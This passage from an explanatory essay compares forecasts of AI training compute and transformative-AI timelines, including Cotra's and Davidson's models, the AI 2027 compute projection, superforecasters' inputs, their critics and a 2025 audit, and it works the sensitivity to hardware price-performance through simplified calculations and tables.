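Davidson had gone further and removed price changes altogether. He read "FLOP per dollar" as FLOP per chip and "dollars spent" as the number of chips, on the grounds that after the wake-up, factories would limit the world's computing power more than budgets would. A forecaster can also write the calculation without any dollars:

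training compute = speed per unit of chip area × area produced × share used in one run × length of the run × utilisation

Forecasters can estimate a developer's compute from chip production without knowing chip prices. Suppose that factories produce 5 billion square millimetres of working AI chips in a year, the equivalent of about 6 million H100s. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a 16-bit speed of about 1.2e12 FLOP/s per square millimetre. At that speed, a developer who uses a tenth of the year's output for 90 days at 40% utilisation gets about 1.9e27 FLOP.

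The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the non-profit AI Futures Project, projects that the world's AI compute will grow about 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of about 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. More efficient chips contribute a factor of about 1.35 a year and higher production about 1.65. The leading company's share rises to 15–20% of the total. The forecast doesn't need a ceiling on growth because it covers less than three years.

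Both the total and the efficiency term are consistent with the data so far. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that buyers received the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s in the last quarter of 2024 and 5.3 million in the last quarter of 2025. With estimates for the missing quarters, sales from 2023 to the end of 2025 come to very roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, compared with the 18 million in use by then under the forecast's growth rate. Epoch AI's way of scoring 4-bit arithmetic inflates the sales figure somewhat.

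Efficiency, measured as 16-bit speed per unit of chip area, grew by a factor of about 1.37 a year from NVIDIA's A100 in 2020 to its GB200 in late 2024. Nearly all of that gain came with the H100. The GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but its two large pieces of silicon have a combined area of about 1,600 square millimetres, so its speed per unit of area is only about 1.3 times as high. A forecast based on speed per chip would have counted the second piece of silicon as technical progress.

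The AI Futures Project's later AI Futures Model takes users' projections of the compute available for training and experiments, and calculates how quickly AI software improves. It does not derive a price either. It also leaves out AI speeding up hardware research, which is central to Davidson's model. This omission matters little over a few years, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, but it could matter a lot over decades.

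The main advantage of counting chips is that sellers' margins don't affect the count. A forecaster who relied on B200 rental prices in 2026 would have concluded that a dollar bought less than half as much compute in October as in January, yet the chips already installed were as fast as before, and the total was growing. If NVIDIA halved its prices tomorrow, the number of chips would not change until someone built more factories. Forecasters can also see factories under construction several years before they open.

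Production is hard to forecast, though. *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that the world's chip output would grow about 25% a year during an all-out expansion, but considers anything from roughly 10% to 50% possible. Davidson looked at the revenue of TSMC, which manufactures NVIDIA's chips, at weapons production in the Second World War and at the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. The 1.65-fold growth in *AI 2027* is much faster because AI chips can displace other products in existing factories. That source of growth ends once most advanced production goes to AI. Chip area may also not be the bottleneck, since accelerators need memory, packaging and electricity too.

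Davidson put the realistic maximum share for one training run at about 10% of the world's yearly computing, for instance 30% of all chips for four months. An estimate he commissioned put the capacity of the world's discrete GPUs in 2022 at about 2e28 FLOP a year, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten. A tenth of that is 1,000 times the largest published training run of the time, so the share could grow a great deal before reaching its limit. How fast it grows depends on whether a developer can outbid other buyers for the chips.

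For that reason, the chip-based method suits a forecast of the next few years better than one for 2050. It estimates how much compute exists, but not whether anyone can afford to train on it. Over several decades, a forecaster would have to project chip quality, factory output and the developer's share, and could not check the result against a budget. A long-run forecast in dollars can leave out temporary shortages and high profit margins, because each changes the price only by a limited factor.

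### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | Starting level | Growth | Ceiling | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Roughly 100 MIPS per $1,000 (supercomputers) | About one doubling a year to 2020 | None used | Within about a factor of two, after conversion to FLOP/s |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 1e16 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2020 | Tenfold by the early 2030s, then a billionfold by the mid-2040s | None before the mid-2040s | Almost 400 times too high for 2020 |
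| Cotra, 2020 | 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2025 | Doubling every 2.5 years | 1e24 FLOP per dollar | Start about three times too low for an owned H100; growth close |
| Davidson, 2023 | About 3.6e17 FLOP per dollar (his example of a rented A100) | 5.2 doublings per doubling of cumulative research | Returns fall to zero near physical limits | Expected slowdown in the 2020s has not appeared |
| GATE, 2025 | 1e18 operations per year per dollar | 27.5% a year at first, then dependent on research | 1e23 operations per year per dollar | Start matches the H100; too early to test growth |
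| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 10 million H100 equivalents | 2.25-fold a year, of which 1.35 from better chips | None; ends in 2027 | Close to sales up to the end of 2025 |
| AI Futures Model | Compute path supplied as an input | Set by that path | No price ceiling | No price forecast to test |

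## How much does the assumption move the forecast date?

If a transformative model needs 1e30 FLOP, changing the doubling time of price-performance from 2.5 years to 1.7 or 4.1 years moves the forecast date by little more than a year. If it needs 1e36 FLOP, the same changes move the date by six to eight years. Other inputs can matter more, above all the pace of algorithmic progress.

### A simplified forecast

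A simplified version of Cotra's model shows the effect. In 2025, a developer spends $1 billion on the largest training run and a dollar buys 4e17 FLOP, so the run gets 4e26 FLOP. Spending doubles every two years until 2040, when it reaches $181 billion, and then grows by 3% a year. Better algorithms halve the required training compute every three years.

For a requirement of 1e32 FLOP and Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years, the calculation is:

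1. The requirement is 250,000 times what the developer can afford in 2025, a gap of 17.9 doublings.
2. Each year, spending closes 0.50 doublings of the gap, algorithms 0.33 and hardware 0.40, for a total of 1.23.
3. The gap closes after about 14.5 years, around 2040.

For 1e36 FLOP, the gap is 31.2 doublings, of which 18.5 occur by 2040. After that, spending contributes only 0.04 doublings a year and the total rate falls to 0.78, so the remaining 12.7 doublings take another 16 years.

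| Training requirement (FLOP) | Date if price-performance doubles every 1.7 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 4.1 years | Range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e30 | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 | 2.5 |
| 1e32 | 2038 | 2040 | 2043 | 5 |
| 1e34 | 2043 | 2048 | 2054 | 10 |
| 1e36 | 2050 | 2056 | 2064 | 14 |

None of these dates depends on the ceiling of 1e24, because FLOP per dollar never gets above about 1% of it.

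Hardware matters more for the larger requirements partly because developers take longer to reach them, so a difference in growth rates has more time to build up. The slowdown in spending also makes hardware matter more. Hardware provides about a third of each year's progress until 2040 and about half afterwards. A missing doubling of price-performance delays the date by about ten months before 2040 and by more than fifteen months afterwards.

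If spending slowed in 2030 instead of 2040, the three dates for 1e32 FLOP would be 2041, 2045 and 2050. With the compute requirement unchanged, the earlier slowdown would widen the range from five years to nine.

Errors in the starting price level shift the forecast date less than their size suggests. With Cotra's 9.5-fold revision of 2022, hardware reaches every price about eight years earlier, but the forecast date moves only 2.6 years earlier for 1e32 FLOP and 4.2 years earlier for 1e36, because growth in spending and better algorithms would have made up much of the difference anyway. The threefold gap between her original forecast and the real cost of training on an owned H100 in 2025 shifts the date by 1.3 to 2 years.

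### The superforecasters' version

Forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allow a similar comparison using Cotra's full model. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on existential risk and related subjects, who made their forecasts from June to October. Each question relevant to Cotra's model was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters, and Hadshar converted their median answers into inputs for the model.

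| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 3.8e18 in 2025 (revised figure) | 7e17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the training requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

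(Cotra's reasoning about spending from 2025 to 2040 gives a doubling time of about two years, the figure in the simplified forecast. Hadshar took the 2.5 years from her model's settings.)

Hadshar inferred the superforecasters' halving time from their price forecasts for 2024 and 2050. Those forecasts imply that a dollar will buy 5.7e19 FLOP in 2050, about 80 times as much as in 2024. Cotra's original curve is about seven times higher in 2050.

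Forecasters who expected high prices argued that progress had slowed since 2010 and would get harder near physical limits. One team cited the semiconductor industry's own roadmap. Others worried about a war over Taiwan, an economic decline, scarce materials or weak demand for more efficient chips. Some thought designers would turn from faster arithmetic to better memory. Forecasters who expected lower prices pointed to a long-run tenfold gain every decade, or a doubling every three years, and to the chance that optical or quantum computing would cut prices suddenly.

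Many forecasters also started from old prices. The question's description linked to an outdated Wikipedia article on GPU prices. One team reported that most forecasters had relied on it and so predicted future prices higher than existing chips had already reached. Five of that team's eight forecasters had used faulty data.

The old data clearly made the 2024 forecast too pessimistic, but its effect on the halving time is less certain. If the forecasters had doubled their figure for 2024 and kept the one for 2050, the inferred halving time would have risen from 4.1 to 4.9 years. More likely, they would have raised both figures and left the halving time about the same. The 4.1-year figure is therefore weak evidence about the speed of hardware progress.

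Hadshar ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs but kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements. The "most aggressive" version combines the lowest hardware prices the group thought plausible with the highest spending and the fastest algorithmic progress, while the "most conservative" version uses the opposite extremes.

| Inputs | Compute affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
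|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The 40-year difference between the medians makes the disagreement look larger than it is. With the superforecasters' inputs, the probability rises by less than one percentage point a year after 2050, so a modest difference in probability delays reaching 50% by many years. The two forecasts differ by 26 percentage points in 2050 and 18 in 2100.

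Hadshar found that the growth of spending was the biggest single cause of the difference and that the halving time of compute prices was the other main one. The simplified forecast gives a rough idea of their relative size. For a requirement of 1e34 FLOP that still halves every three years:

- With all of Cotra's original inputs, the date is 2048.
- With the superforecasters' starting level and halving time for hardware, it is 2052.
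- With their starting level and doubling time for spending, it is about 2060.
- With both changes, it is 2066.

Spending alone therefore accounts for about 12 of the 18 years, and hardware alone for a little over four. The other two years arise because slow growth in one increases the delay caused by slow growth in the other. The superforecasters' starting level for hardware is higher than Cotra's original one, and without that difference hardware alone would add almost six years.

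Leaving algorithmic progress unchanged is reasonable here. The tournament asked only about image classification, where Cotra expected faster gains than on the varied tasks of a transformative model. When Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years to allow for this, the full model's results barely changed.

The superforecasters arrived at their low spending forecast mostly by applying a modest multiplier to current costs, which some of them thought had stayed near $10 million for several years. Cotra had instead asked what a company could raise if it expected to build a transformative model. The low spending forecast delays the superforecasters' version of the timeline more than any other input, but by 2023 the most expensive training run had already cost more than the $35 million they predicted for 2024, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

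The experts' answers were generally closer to Cotra's, but their median inputs led to similar results. Only their most aggressive inputs produced a higher probability than hers, at 51% by 2050.

The superforecasters themselves were also more skeptical than the 2090 date suggests. A survey after the tournament defined transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. Their median probability of this happening by 2070 was 3.75%, whereas Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs. Most of that gap must come from doubts about her estimates of training requirements or about the whole approach.

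### Does the model only restate Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was essentially an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone will be able to afford almost any training run, including one that repeats the computation of evolution, so the biological comparisons would add little to the forecast.

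In the simplified forecast, if hardware stopped improving in 2025, a developer could afford 1e30 FLOP only about four years later than with Cotra's doubling time, because higher spending and better algorithms would make up most of the difference. The date would move from 2040 to 2054 for 1e32 FLOP, and from 2056 to 2090 for 1e36. Nostalgebraist's objection is therefore weak for small compute requirements but strong for the large ones that dominate the second half of the century.

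Scott Alexander answered the objection in a February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post looking back at Cotra's forecast. He wrote that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth, and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date from them. But the comparison is too generous to Cotra, because almost nobody expects a meteor in the next fifty years, while informed people disagree about whether chips can improve for that long. Cotra herself trusted her price curve only until about 2040.

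Alexander makes a better argument, based on events. He wrote that advanced AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law ends, so the later part of the price curve hardly matters. He also credited nostalgebraist with noting, almost in passing, that Cotra had done little research on algorithmic progress, and he thinks that is where her forecast actually failed.

### Single values and wide uncertainty

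In a passage that Alexander quotes, Marius Hobbhahn called Cotra's model overconfident because it used single fixed values for the halving time of compute prices and for algorithmic efficiency. He wanted it to use distributions that could change over time.

Matthew Barnett had made much the same complaint in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. He thought that a distribution with a median of about 2052 could not represent everything Cotra was unsure of when her model treated three of its four main inputs as certain. He acknowledged that she had tested the model with other values and had not presented it as her complete view. But he concluded that the model should hardly narrow anyone's prior uncertainty, and his own ran from roughly 10 to 100 years.

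Holden Karnofsky wrote that even the most demanding compute requirements would probably become affordable this century. Barnett, who thought Cotra's price forecast too optimistic, replied that this conclusion resulted mainly from the assumed fall in prices. With the conservative settings in Cotra's own sensitivity analysis, nobody comes close to affording the evolution anchor's compute requirement by 2100.

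One reply in the thread pointed out that more uncertainty should also make early dates more likely, so Barnett's argument was a reason to give AI by 2030 a higher probability. That is correct for the model as a whole, but uncertainty about hardware does little to make early dates more likely. In the simplified forecast, a doubling time of 1.7 years makes 1e30 FLOP affordable only 1.2 years sooner. If algorithms improved threefold a year, as recent estimates suggest, the date would move from 2034 to 2029. A distribution for hardware would mostly widen the later part of the forecast, while one for algorithms would also widen the earlier part.

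Another commenter, who works in the semiconductor industry, questioned whether anyone could keep paying for the progress. The cost of a leading-edge chip factory doubles about every four years (Rock's law), while the world economy takes roughly 25 years to double. TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion and opened in 2020, when world output was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost 1% of world output by 2047 and all of it by about 2080. The commenter estimated that if investment in factories had driven recent progress, holding that investment at a constant share of the economy could lengthen a doubling time of 3.5 years to about 20.

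Others replied that factory output had grown along with factory cost, so the cost per chip had stayed fairly steady, and that manufacturers could build smaller factories if they ran short of capital. The first commenter answered that a factory at half the price would produce much less than half the output, because some machines cannot shrink. For instance, a weaker laser in the most advanced chip-printing machines would produce no usable light. Neither side had public data on how much efficiency a smaller factory would lose. If the doubling time rose to twenty years in 2047, the simplified forecast for 1e36 FLOP would move from 2056 to 2064, while the dates for 1e30 and 1e32 would stay the same.

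The model also treats hardware and algorithms as independent, which probably understates hardware's importance. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that researchers need compute to develop and test new methods. Some innovations require training large models, while others use few operations in total but need a lot of hardware at once. Barnett similarly argued that slower hardware progress would leave researchers with less computing power to test their ideas.

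For example, suppose price-performance doubled every 4.1 years and, as a result, algorithms halved the compute requirement every four years instead of three. Slower hardware would then delay the forecast date for 1e36 FLOP by 14 years, to 2070. The delay would be eight years if algorithms still halved the requirement every three years.

### The 2025 audit

Alexander's explanation of what went wrong relies on a 2025 audit by John Crox, who compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. Alexander made the same comparison for Cotra's forecast. In his table, FLOP per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year in Cotra's forecast, 1.1-fold in Davidson's and 1.4-fold in Epoch AI's data. Growth of 1.4-fold a year is a doubling about every two years, which is within the range of other measurements since 2020.

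Cotra and Davidson were also fairly close on spending. Alexander puts growth in physical training compute at 3.6-fold a year, including the effect of longer training runs, which neither forecast counted. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which both forecasters put at about 30% a year. Epoch AI's figure is 200%, so the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* uses the same rate.

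The table applies these corrections one at a time to the simplified forecast with a doubling time of 2.5 years.

| Change | Date for 1e32 FLOP | Date for 1e36 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 2056 |
| FLOP per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year | 2039 | 2053 |
| FLOP per dollar starts 9.5 times higher | 2037 | 2052 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 2032 | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware stops improving | 2034 | 2040 |

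With algorithmic progress this fast, the hardware assumption barely changes the forecast date. Price-performance doubling times of 1.7 and 4.1 years give dates less than two years apart, even for 1e36 FLOP.

Cotra arrived at her low figure by adjusting an estimate from Hernandez and Brown, her main source. They had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months, falling 44-fold in seven years. She lengthened the halving time to 2–3.5 years because she expected slower progress on broad tasks than on a benchmark many researchers were trying to improve. Keeping it at 16 months would move the date for 1e36 FLOP from 2056 to 2045. Her adjustment therefore moved the date further than any plausible change to her hardware doubling time would.

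According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains. This supports his view that Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction. It also makes the estimate of "threefold a year" much less certain than the measured growth of price-performance.

Cotra's growth rates after 2025 multiply to only about 2.4-fold a year, but Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year and that the real figure was 10.7. He also gives 3.6 as the figure for physical compute alone in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the date in Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2034. Alexander reports that the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but for that result Crox had also lowered the training requirement from 1e36 to about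 2e32 FLOP, on the grounds that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate a few percent of AI research.

A critic of the retrospective disputed its conclusion that Cotra's method was sound apart from one or two bad inputs. Around 2024, developers learned to improve models by letting them compute for longer before answering, instead of relying on ever larger training runs. The critic thought this was the kind of change that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had said would disrupt Cotra's calculation. Alexander thinks the change was too small to explain an error of this size. A commenter who partly defended Cotra added that long computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers cannot rely on it indefinitely. Where they do use it, cheaper hardware lowers the cost of each answer but does not bring forward the date when a training run becomes affordable.

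The small effect of hardware in the 2025 comparison also depends on algorithms continuing to improve. To reach 1e36 FLOP by 2038, algorithms would have to reduce the training requirement about a millionfold. If they improved threefold a year but stopped improving in 2031, after a thousandfold gain, the forecast date would be 2057 with Cotra's doubling time. It would be 2048 if price-performance doubled every 1.7 years and 2075 if it doubled every 4.1 years, a range of 27 years.
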